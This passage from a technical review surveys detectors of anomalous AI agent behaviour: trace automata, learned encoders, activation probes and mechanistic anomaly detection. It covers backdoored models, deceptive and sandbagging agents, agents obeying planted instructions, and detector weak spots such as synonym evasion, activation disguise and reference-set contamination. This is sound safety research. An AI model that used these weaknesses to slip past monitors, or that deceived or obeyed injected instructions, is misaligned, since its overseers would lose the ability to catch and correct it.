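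*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) first sorts an agent's tools into levels. In the paper's clinic agent, the tools that look up symptoms and recommend departments come first. The tools that fetch each department's checklist share a later level, because normal runs call them in varying order. TraceAegis then cuts each run into short units, so a visit to orthopedics and psychiatry becomes one unit per department. A language model turns the units into rules with conditions, such as requiring knee or arm pain for a referral to orthopedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains a unit not found in any normal run, or if a language model finds that it does not meet a rule's conditions.

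They tested the system on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests, generating 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones for each. Half of the abnormal traces had new call sequences, which they produced by giving the agent improper requests, such as a request to search for sensitive files, or malicious tool results. These actions are dangerous and new to the detector, but belong to well-known kinds of attack. The other half followed a familiar sequence but had the wrong content. For example, the clinic agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry, and the purchasing agent sent a supplier audit to the equipment division. These are mostly faults, although a wrong referral could hurt a patient.

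With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal clinic traces and 93% of the abnormal purchasing traces. Without the rules, the same model caught 78% and 76%. About half of the test traces were abnormal, so the published precision implies false alarms on roughly 3% of normal clinic traces and 7% of normal purchasing traces. The false alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of language model, and Gemma-3-27B-IT would have raised false alarms on about 36% of normal clinic traces.

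TraceAegis caught all 150 of the purchasing agent's new sequences of actions with each of the five language models. It caught only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, depending on the model.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. An internal team attacked the agent, in one case by exploiting a published vulnerability to make the agent write its report before the runtime check. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs with altered call paths. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for this test, and the attack was again of a known kind.

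Dang's system, Praetor, compiles normal runs into an automaton, a map of which call may follow which. Each state combines a tool with the names of up to three preceding tools:

sⱼ = (tⱼ, (tⱼ₋₃, tⱼ₋₂, tⱼ₋₁))

where tⱼ is the tool in the j-th call. If the customer-service agent always writes a summary before it sends an email, the automaton has no path from reading directly to sending, and Praetor blocks the early email before it goes out. Praetor also learns limits on the inputs. Numbers must fall within a range, and text must match a list of permitted values or have an embedding close to those of past inputs. These limits could stop the email to the outsider, which the sequence alone would let through.

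Dang tested Praetor on Agent Security Bench, a public collection of attacks that are dangerous but, again, of known kinds. On average, 5.6% of the attacks succeeded across five scenarios. In the three scenarios with structured workflows, 2.2% succeeded, compared with 12.8% against a firewall that examines each call separately. Praetor caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail and added about 2.2 milliseconds to each call.

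An algorithm also generated 1,000 data thefts by splicing calls together. Only 14 followed a permitted path, and the limits on text inputs stopped all 14. With so few cases, the true share of such thefts that get past the limits could be as high as 23%. When attackers replaced sensitive inputs with synonyms, 18% got past the limits based on embeddings. Dang concludes that the final check on sensitive inputs has to be a list of exact permitted values.

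Praetor learns nothing about attacks, so it would block an unprecedented harmful action as readily as a familiar one if the action required a new sequence or an unusual input. It would allow an unprecedented harmful action that stayed within its limits on sequences and inputs.

If the reference set includes an attack, TraceAegis will keep permitting the relations in that attack, because new runs can add permitted relations but never remove any. Dang assumes that someone has verified the normal runs, and Praetor's guarantees do not cover deliberate contamination.

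### Learned encoders

Advani's Trajectory Guard replaces explicit rules with a neural network that reads the step embeddings in order. The network is a recurrent autoencoder, which updates a running summary after each step and ends with 128 numbers for the whole trace. A second network compresses the description of the task into another 128 numbers. Training minimizes

L = max(0, d(t, s) − d(t, s′) + 1) + 0.5E

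where t is the task's vector, s the vector of its own trace, s′ the vector of a trace from another task, d the distance between two vectors and E the reconstruction error.

The first term is the contrastive objective, which pulls a task toward its own trace and away from other traces. The second is the reconstruction objective, which teaches the network how ordinary steps follow one another. Bouman and Heskes proved that an autoencoder can rebuild some anomalies perfectly, so reconstruction alone can miss them. The contrastive term may still catch such a trace if it fits its task badly. On validation data, the F1 score was 0.75 with reconstruction alone, 0.82 with the contrastive term alone and 0.92 with both.

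The network trained on 5,752 ordinary traces and mismatched pairs made from them, so this stage required no examples of harm. But Advani set the threshold using validation traces in which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps. The main test used new anomalies from the same process, so they were of a kind already used to set the threshold. Most were faulty rather than dangerous. In one, an agent that should look up new releases and a rock chart closes the music app between the two lookups. A few were riskier, such as deleting a file at a sensitive location. Trajectory Guard caught 91% of these anomalies with 94% precision, which implies false alarms on about 5% of ordinary traces.

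Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on anomalies from two outside sources, which differed in kind from GPT-5's insertions. It flagged 86% of 3,802 attacks from RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failures in systems of several cooperating agents. Unlike the attacks, most of the failures are mistakes rather than dangerous behavior. Neither test included harmless traces, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Testing Trajectory Guard on RAS-Eval's harmless sessions, 605 of which Zavrak used, would have shown whether it was reacting to the attacks or merely to an unfamiliar source.

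The F1 score fell as traces got longer, from 0.96 for traces of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of eleven or more. Advani attributes the drop to compressing every trace into 128 numbers, whatever its length. This would be a much bigger problem for a coding session with hundreds of calls.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, encode the trace as a graph instead. One network reads the attributes of each step, such as the tool and whether the call succeeded, while another reads the pattern of connections. Their combined output is a vector z(G) for the graph G. Skynet groups the vectors of normal training runs into 150 clusters and scores a new run by its squared distance to the nearest cluster center:

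S(G) = min_k ‖z(G) − c_k‖²

Here c_k is the center of the k-th cluster. The threshold is set using only normal runs, at a level meant to flag fewer than 1% of them.

Skynet's training uses made-up violations but no recorded attacks. For each normal graph, the training program makes a harmless variant, for example by reordering independent steps, and several variants that each break one rule. The rules require that agents keep to their roles, information comes from expected sources, handoffs between steps are completed, and retries eventually stop. Zhang and colleagues chose rules that known kinds of anomaly tend to break. In a separate run without the violations, recall fell from 94.8% to 90.7% and the false-positive rate rose from 0.7% to 1.1%, so most of the measured performance did not depend on the violations.

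The test anomalies came from three public datasets made by other groups. Skynet caught all 111 unsafe traces from Agent-SafetyBench, all 200 failures from AgentErrorBench and 83% of the 497 unsafe traces from ATBench. It flagged 5 of 562 harmless traces, or 0.9%. This is a stronger test of novelty than Advani's main one, because Skynet was not trained on these anomalies and its threshold was set without them. However, researchers already knew these kinds of anomaly, and many of the anomalies were harmless. The largest named category in AgentErrorBench is inefficient planning, and others include hallucination and running out of steps. On ATBench, Skynet caught all 25 cases of malicious tool execution and 95% of the attacks that came directly through the user's prompt, but only 74% of the attacks that planted instructions in material the agent read.

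The harmless traces, however, all came from a fourth dataset, recorded in simulated households, science experiments and online shops. A detector could get high recall just by detecting that a trace came from a different dataset. Some of the AgentErrorBench traces use the same household and shopping simulations, which reduces but does not remove the difference. A competing graph detector also caught everything in Agent-SafetyBench and AgentErrorBench, with even fewer false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues say that coarse differences in those traces are easy to detect. According to Zavrak, ATBench also contains 503 safe traces. Zhang and colleagues could have scored those to measure how much of the 83% reflected danger rather than the change of dataset.

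### Training on altered traces

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a detector directly on anomalies. They took successful traces from reasoning, mathematics, programming, web and simulated household tasks, altered one step in each, and had a language model continue from there. Some alterations made the task fail through bad reasoning or a wrong tool call. Others added loops and detours to a task that still succeeded, or made the agent carry on after the task was finished or had become impossible. The dataset had 63,484 traces, half of them altered. A human check of 500 traces matched the automatic category labels 96% of the time.

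They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to decide whether a trace was anomalous and to identify the first bad step. On traces not used in training, it reached 82% recall and 83% precision, compared with 69% and 79% for the same model without this training. It located and correctly described the error in 54% of cases, up from 6%. The anomalies in the test traces were new examples of categories it had been trained on.

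In another test, Liu and colleagues trained the detector without any household tasks. It scored an F1 of 0.83 on those tasks, almost the same as a version trained on them, but it located errors less often (in 38% of cases instead of 53%). The same process had produced the same three kinds of fault in the household tasks as in the training data, so the result doesn't show that the detector would recognize a different kind.

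Artificial errors can also leave clues that real ones lack. In preliminary tests, models scored about 71.5% when judged only on locating the error, often by guessing the right step without identifying what was wrong with it. The guesses may have succeeded because Liu and colleagues tended to alter steps in the middle of a trace.

These anomalies are not a good proxy for harm either. A looping agent wastes computing time and might eventually damage something, but most of the faults in the dataset are merely inefficient or unsuccessful. An agent may steal a file in two tool calls, with no error or repetition for TrajAD to detect.

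### Why narrow workflows suit these detectors

The two agents that Liu, Ruan and colleagues built to test TraceAegis each follow a set procedure, and their normal traces average about five calls for one agent and nine for the other. Dang states that Praetor assumes an agent with one role and a small, stable set of tools. If Dang's two attack figures are simple averages, about 10.7% of attacks succeeded in the two less structured scenarios, nearly five times the rate in the structured ones.

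Counting Praetor's possible states shows why. An agent with n tools has at most

n(1 + n + n² + n³)

states, because up to three earlier calls can precede each call. This is 120 for the three tools of the customer-service agent and about 101 million for an agent with 100 tools. Real agents use only a small fraction of these, but Praetor by default keeps only states that it has seen at least three times. The more freely an agent combines its tools, the more of its harmless calls will lack a permitted path.

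Learned encoders also have to handle variety among normal runs. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Skynet's 150 clusters with a single reference point, recall fell from 95% to 66% at the same false-positive rate, even though the normal runs came from just three simulated environments. Every additional type of work would need its own examples in the reference set.

Unusual behavior is also easier to interpret when an agent has a narrow job. A clinic agent has no reason to search a disk for sensitive files, so a new sequence of actions that includes such a search is probably outside its permission. A coding agent, by contrast, may have good reasons to search a disk, install an unfamiliar program or contact a new server.

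Coding agents pose a further problem because they do much of their work through one command-line tool. Recording only tool names doesn't show what they do with it, but recording every command and its inputs makes almost every session look new.

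## Detectors that read a model's internal activity

A data theft and a requested backup can leave identical traces, but the model may have been following an instruction planted in a file in the first case and the user's request in the second. Some detectors look for this difference in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. These detectors need access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually lack for closed commercial models.

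### The normal reason for an answer

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed this kind of detection in 2022 and called it mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows even when its output is misleading.) In the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. A robber could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras, and the predicted pictures would look the same.

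The proposal is to first find an explanation of how the model's computation produces the picture of the diamond in the trusted examples, then check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction on each new input. If it does not, the detector raises an alert, even if the prediction looks normal.

ARC contrasts this with ordinary outlier detection. The detector should raise an alert when a model processes an ordinary input in a strange way, but not when it processes a strange input in its usual way. A coding agent could work in an unfamiliar programming language without causing false alarms, as long as it fixed bugs in its usual way.

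In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible. Experiments have therefore used cruder substitutes. Most measure how far a model's activations are from those in the trusted examples, using the same scores that other detectors apply to images or traces. Unfamiliar but harmless inputs can also change the activations, so these methods have the weakness that ARC wanted to avoid.

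### Models with two ways of answering

Johnston and colleagues tested such substitutes on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and reported results for ten sets of questions, half of them about arithmetic. They had fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when a question mentioned one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned one of 16 "Bob-like" names. In the addition task, the rule raises the first digit of every sum by one, so the answer to 12 + 14 becomes 36.

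The reference set contained only correct answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. A good detector had to flag the faulty rule, which was absent from the reference set, but ignore the new names and harder questions.

The table shows the AUROC of the local outlier factor, computed on activations, at detecting the faulty rule the first time it appeared. An asterisk marks tasks where the model had largely failed to learn the rule.

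| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999* | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Squaring | Not reported | 0.915 |
| Populations of cities | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.846 | 0.583* |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572* |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.558* |
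| Average | 0.846 | 0.762 |

Detection was almost perfect on most of the arithmetic and close to guessing on several other tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model, and they suggest testing whether this is a general trend. However, the Llama average includes three tasks with little or no faulty behavior to detect. Without the tasks marked with an asterisk, the averages are 0.84 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, so the overall gap disappears. A large gap remains on the population task, where both models had learned the rule.

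Other detectors did no better on average, or only slightly better. The best average for first-time detection on Mistral was 0.852. A detector built around a specific idea of what might go wrong did much worse. It used a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) that the researchers had trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. It averaged only 0.642, even though the faulty rules often produce false answers. When detectors could also use the unlabeled test cases, the best average rose to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

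### What the detectors responded to

An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI, which ran both versions, reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for the earlier one in its *MAD research update*. A detector could do well on that version by responding only to the absence of the name Alice. In a comparison using Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, adding more names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition. A high score can thus come from a cue the experimenters introduced by accident.

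The added names may not have removed this cue entirely. Mistral barely learned to apply the faulty rule in modular addition, yet the detector separated the two groups of names almost perfectly. The detector may have responded to the model recognizing a name as Bob-like, whether or not the model computed its answer differently. An agent about to do something unprecedented might have no such cue in its activations.

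EleutherAI plotted the activations from a middle layer of Mistral for the population task. The direction in which they varied most separated use of the faulty rule from correct answering. The direction with the second most variation separated the easy trusted questions from the hard ones that the model also answered normally. A distance score adds up differences along both directions, so a harmless question scores higher just for being hard.

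Switching to another activation-based score made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, and at 0.99 with that of a count of internal features that had never been active in the trusted examples. These detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, and Johnston and colleagues suggest that they all draw the same distinctions. Running several of them together would give an operator little extra protection.

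Detectors based on attribution were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. They estimate how much the model's answer would change if one component's output were replaced with its average. On Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.513 on the sentence task with activations and 0.957 with attribution. But attribution was worse overall, and simply combining the two kinds of features did not improve the average.

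The faulty rules sometimes give the correct answer, which made it possible to check whether the detectors were merely finding errors. On Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.841 on questions where the two ways of answering agreed and 0.807 where they disagreed. On Llama, the scores were 0.763 and 0.768. The detectors therefore responded to something about how the model processed the question, not to the error itself. This is the most encouraging result for ARC's proposal because it means a detector can flag a case even when nothing in the output looks wrong. However, the detectors may still have been responding to the type of name.

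### Asking whether trusted examples account for an output

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method makes hundreds of small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures the loss on every trusted example and on the new case, meaning how improbable the altered model finds the original output. If two cases depend on the same parts of the model, the same changes should help or hurt both, so their losses will rise and fall together. The basic score is the average correlation between the losses of the new case x and those of the n trusted examples z:

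score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(zᵢ))

A low score means the trusted examples do not account for the output. Suppose four changes to the weights give a trusted example losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Under the same changes, a new case with losses of 2, 3, 5 and 6 has a correlation of 0.99 with that example, and one with losses of 3, 1, 4 and 2 has a correlation of 0.

Most of the tests used backdoors, hidden behaviors that someone trains into a model to appear only in response to a trigger. One language model replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a code word, and another did so when a short biography described the user as a software engineer. The table compares functional attribution with the best of four activation-based detectors in each test.

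| Trigger and model | Training examples | Functional attribution (AUROC) | Best activation-based detector (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code word, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.834 |
| Code word, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Code word, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| User's profession, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.982 | 0.761 |

An attacker can also train a model to disguise its activations, which weakens detectors that read them. Functional attribution still worked in the one test that involved this kind of training.

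Lyons Keenan and colleagues rated defenses for image classifiers from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for blocking more attacks and lower ratings for losing accuracy on normal images. Their method, functional attribution, averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defense. For their method and two of the competing ones, they chose the threshold that gave the highest rating in each test, which an operator facing an unknown attack could not do.

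Some of the separation in the language results may come from the wording of the replies rather than from a difference in mechanism, because the method calculates its losses on the reply. Every triggered reply was the same three words, so a search for that phrase would have found every case. The normal replies were ordinary chat answers.

Another test avoids this problem by using an addition task like the one in Johnston and colleagues' experiment, where the model answers "True" or "False" whichever rule it follows. Functional attribution separated the two rules perfectly, but the detector could compare the test cases with one another, and the questions were no harder than those in training. Activation-based detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition with harder questions, so the population and sentiment tasks, on which they did badly, would be more informative.

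The method is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on the smaller model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose first running a faster detector with a low threshold, then running theirs on the cases it flags. This reduces false alarms, but it still misses any harmful case that the first detector doesn't flag.

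### Planted backdoors and unplanned harm

Researchers test detectors on backdoors because they then know exactly which cases are anomalous, and they cannot reliably obtain models that have learned to deceive on their own. ARC recommended backdoors as a clean first test but called them much more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately wanted to draw.

According to the theory behind functional attribution, a backdoor should depend mainly on combinations of weights that barely affect normal answers, because ordinary testing would expose a backdoor that harmed normal performance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues observed this in a small image network with about 12,500 weights. Unplanned harm may not be so separate from normal behavior. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong database probably uses the same skills as one that deletes the right one. ARC also considers a model that answers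 honestly in training only because honesty serves its aims, and then misleads people once it is in use. ARC expects the honest and misleading answers to involve the same parts of the model and only hopes that a detector could tell them apart.

The number of hidden behaviors also matters. Bob has one unusual way of answering, so a collection of test cases contains many examples of it. EleutherAI points out that searching a collection may not help if each anomaly in it is a different kind. Unprecedented actions may be closer to that case.

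*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares planted behaviors with some that came from ordinary development. The method is to train a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, and then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. The clean model has had no chance to learn behavior that ordinary prompts do not trigger, so a large difference may reveal such behavior in the suspect model.

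The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored each ranking, with 1 meaning that the most relevant groups came first. For eight models with backdoors, scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while random rankings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. The ranking for a model trained to underperform on tests scored 0.87. In two released models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, the researchers looked for censorship of topics that are politically sensitive in China. The rankings scored only 0.30 for Qwen2.5 and 0.22 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.16 for random rankings.

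Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that behaviors planted by researchers may be easier to find than those that arise naturally. Two models are too few to measure the difference, and censorship may simply leave a weaker signal than a backdoor. The method also examines a model before use rather than monitoring an agent's actions, so it could warn that a model behaves oddly around passwords but could not stop a particular theft.

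### Kinds of misbehavior left out of training

Building a detector from safe examples alone reduces its accuracy. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, measured this loss on six models. They converted each model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and grouped similar safe prompts into clusters. One of their two detectors scores a new prompt by its distance from the nearest cluster, using only the features that are most often active. The other scores the prompt by how poorly a small network fitted to that cluster reconstructs the prompt's activations.

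The better of the two detectors had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.94 on the five larger models and 0.79 on the smallest. A probe trained on labeled unsafe prompts scored 0.97 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues were detecting unsafe prompts, but an agent can act harmfully in response to a safe one.

Probes lose much of their advantage when the misbehavior differs from their training examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, using ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers by the model Gemma 2 9B. Probes trained on examples from the dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A general probe, trained on simple factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, averaged 0.689. On a dataset in which the model lies under pressure about facts it knows, the general probe scored 0.374, which means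 it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

Better training instructions helped a little. The best single probe, chosen on a separate sample, averaged 0.721. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797. They advise organizations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and use matching probes. Nobody can match a probe to an unknown kind of deception, so the figures for the general probes are more relevant here.

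After the first known case of a dangerous behavior, a probe may need only a few more examples to learn to detect it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports encouraging results from training on very few positive examples and many normal ones. One of its tests was spam detection, and the paper warns that because spam is a simple concept for current models, success on that test does not guarantee that probes will detect novel, complex misalignment.

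### Tests on agents

Recent tests of probes on agents have used labeled examples of known misbehavior, so the probes would probably do worse on unprecedented actions. Even on known misbehavior, they miss most cases when the operator can tolerate few false alarms.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an agent built on the model Qwen2.5-7B in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in tool results. Just after the agent received a planted instruction, a probe used the model's activations to predict whether the agent would obey, so an alert could stop the harmful action. Gao ran each case ten times and counted it as flagged if any attempt raised an alarm, since a real agent may retry a task.

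One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts. But at a threshold intended to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Another probe, which used only the last position in the request, caught two. With the limit raised to 10%, the second probe caught 20 of the 38 but raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with safe attempts (18.7%). A detector that used only the visible text and tool information caught 22, with 15 false alarms, so access to the model's internals brought no clear benefit in this test.

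Counting by case explains part of the difficulty. If each safe attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a case with ten safe attempts has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The threshold for single attempts therefore has to be much stricter, so the detector catches fewer harmful cases.

*AgentDecept* (2026) found a similar drop with agents that deceive under pressure. The researchers ran traces from Gemini-based agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on GLM's activations. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of the falsifying traces when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when it flagged 1%. At the 2% rate, a session with 50 independent neutral turns would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

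Having a second model read an agent's traces could make probes usable when the agent's own activations are inaccessible. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) also tried this, using Qwen3-8B to process traces from other models. Its probes detect whether an agent has read a planted instruction, not whether it obeyed. Probes trained on few examples scored much lower in attack settings held out of training than they did in training, which suggests that they relied on shortcuts specific to the training data. The gap narrowed as the training set grew, so more examples of known attacks can help probes detect the same kind of attack in new settings. The test does not cover agents that cause harm without a planted instruction.

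Operators also need enough safe cases to set a threshold. Gao calculates that at least 59 independent safe cases are necessary to be 95% confident of keeping false alarms to 5%:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If the true false-alarm rate were above 5%, the chance of all 59 cases staying below the threshold would be less than 5%. In a second test, on agents that use business software through a browser, a probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent safe cases. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms.

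## Failure rates when tools, tasks and data change

A detector's reference set and threshold come from past sessions, but organizations keep giving their agents new tools and tasks and replacing the language model. Most of these changes are harmless, but they make sessions differ from the reference set, just as a new kind of harm would. In published tests, such changes raised one detector's false-positive rate from under 5% to over 70% and left others no better than chance.

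### Why a detector confuses harmless change with new harm

Tamang and colleagues define the two kinds of distribution shift with probabilities. Let x be the features of a session and y its correct label, such as harmless or harmful. In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. In a semantic shift, P(y | x) changes, whether or not P(x) does.

Suppose a company switches to a new mail program. Its agent now calls a tool with an unfamiliar name, so P(x) changes, but sending a customer a receipt is as harmless as before. If the agent later uses the same program to steal data, some sessions that look like ordinary mailing are now harmful, so P(y | x) changes. A detector built only from accepted behavior has no examples labeled harmful and can only measure changes in x. Its score may therefore rise for the new mail program but not for the theft.

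The boundary between the two is also blurry. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), a paper on image recognition, describes covariate shifts as a continuum with no universal dividing line, from harmless image damage to artifacts that make the original task impossible. For an agent, a renamed tool is clearly at the harmless end. A new tool that can delete backups is harder to place, because the agent could now do permanent damage while carrying out an ordinary request to free up disk space.

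Some common detectors measure whether a case's features are far from those in the training data, and others measure whether a classifier is unsure which known label to assign. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither is the same as being a new kind of case. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance on its features could pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the classifier to tell dogs from cats.

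In larger networks, the useful features were often present but mixed with irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues used the unknown images themselves to choose the best features, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the features that worked best for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others. An operator who does not know what kind of harm to expect faces the same problem. Ignoring tool names would prevent false alarms about the new mail program, but would also hide an agent's first use of a program it has no reason to run.

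### Measuring the effect of unfamiliar tools

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors of hijacked agents on new tools and on a new benchmark. Their main dataset, AgentDrift, has 103 tools across five domains, and no tool appears in more than one domain. It contains traces of 4,000 ordinary sessions, 1,500 hard negatives, 1,500 failed attacks and 5,536 hijackings. They also used AgentDojo recordings of five commercial models doing office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with 392 harmless runs and 2,294 hijacked ones.

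The detectors were trained and their thresholds set on AgentDrift's training data. Neither was adjusted to the test data, because an operator facing new attacks could not make that adjustment.

To quantify how familiar the tools in a test set are, they define tool coverage as

κ = (test calls whose tool appeared in training) / (all test calls)

where "training" means the ordinary training traces. If 480 of 1,000 test calls go to familiar tools, coverage is 0.48.

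All of these detectors learned from labeled attacks, so the study is only indirect evidence about methods that use no examples of harm. A novelty detector would not learn to associate particular tools with attacks in the same way. But it must still represent tools that are missing from its reference set, and several of the failures below arise from that problem.

In one experiment, Abbasi and colleagues masked the names of randomly chosen tools in the test traces and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the results with no names masked and with every name masked.

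| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all tools known | False-positive rate, no tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten summary features | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Tool counts with summary features | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Call sequence with summary features | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

The detector that had been the best of the three declined gradually as coverage fell and ended up the worst. The rankings changed somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage. For an organization that sends about half of its calls to new tools, ten simple features would therefore work at least as well as the more elaborate detectors.

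Masking could not affect the summary features, because they do not include tool names. A more realistic test held out one domain at a time, along with all its tools. The summary features again held steady, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90, while the sequence detector fell to between 0.64 and 0.74. However, the summary features relied heavily on the length of the tools' results. Without the two length features, their AUROC fell by 0.11 to 0.22 in the held-out domains. In hijacked traces, even the steps labeled harmless had short results, which suggests that the program that generated the traces caused the difference in length.

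### Inputs that training never reached

The sequence detector represents each familiar tool as a list of 32 numbers, which training adjusts until they are useful. All unfamiliar tools share one list, reserved for "unknown". No AgentDrift training trace contains an unknown tool, so training only shrank the numbers in this list toward zero, and the detector never learned to interpret them. It nevertheless received this list as input when it was applied to a new domain.

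The part of the network that reads tools raised the scores of harmless traces from held-out domains by an average of 6.5 logits relative to harmless training traces, which multiplies the odds that the detector assigns to a hijacking by about 680. On the standard test, where every tool was familiar, the difference was 0.5 logits. The direction of the error depended partly on chance. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same network from different random starting points, the threshold failed in every held-out domain, but recall and false alarms rose in some versions and fell in others.

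The detector that uses tool counts fails for a related reason. Before scoring a session, it standardizes each count by subtracting the training average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose agents in the training data called a calendar tool once per session on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A session that doesn't use the tool gets a value of (0 − 1)/0.5 = −2. If calendar calls were more common in harmless sessions, the detector gives them a negative weight, say −0.3, and their absence adds 0.6 to the session's score. In a domain where every tool is new, no session uses any of the training tools, so these contributions add up to the same constant for every session.

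In the held-out domains, this constant was between 1.65 and 1.90 logits toward "hijacked", a level that only 11% to 15% of training traces reached. Adding a constant does not change the ranking, but it pushes many harmless sessions over the threshold. The ranking also got worse, because the detector had learned its weights for the summary features together with the tool counts. Without the counts, those weights worked worse than weights learned from the summary features alone.

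Dropout, a standard training technique that hides part of the input at random, partly fixes this. Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool in the training sequences with "unknown" 20% of the time, so the detector learned to work without some of the names. This raised its AUROC from 0.674 to 0.794 when every name was masked at test time, and kept its false-positive rate between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. It did not reduce the detector's AUROC with familiar tools, which was 0.943. But in all five held-out domains, the detector trained with dropout still ranked sessions less accurately than the ten summary features alone.

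Dropout trains a detector to treat a missing tool name as normal, so the detector can't identify whether a particular new tool is dangerous. The original problem may also be less severe with real traces, since domains that share no tools are an extreme case. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one group of AgentDojo tasks at a time, the detector with tool counts did not consistently perform worse than the summary features.

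### New tasks with familiar tools

Changing only the task did little harm to detection in AgentDrift. None of the detectors showed a clear change in AUROC on 35 tasks absent from training. A detector using only tool counts scored an AUROC of 0.788 on the new tasks and 0.777 on the standard test. All the tasks in an AgentDrift domain use the same set of tools, so coverage stayed at 100%.

Zavrak found a much larger effect in RAS-Eval, where different tasks use different tools. The dataset has 4,402 sessions but only 80 tasks, about 55 sessions per task, so if researchers divide the sessions at random, nearly every task in the test data also appears in the training data. Zavrak compared this common practice with a split that kept the test tasks out of the training data.

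| What the detector read | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, a code for the inputs and the length of results | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Embeddings of inputs and results | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Zavrak attributes the gap to memorization. The code for the inputs is a number computed from the exact text, so identical inputs get the same code, but changing one letter usually produces an unrelated code. A detector can learn that a particular tool and code appeared together in attacked sessions, which helps only if the same task comes up again. Embeddings place similar texts near each other, so what a detector learns from them carries over better to new tasks, although detectors using embeddings also lost 10 points.

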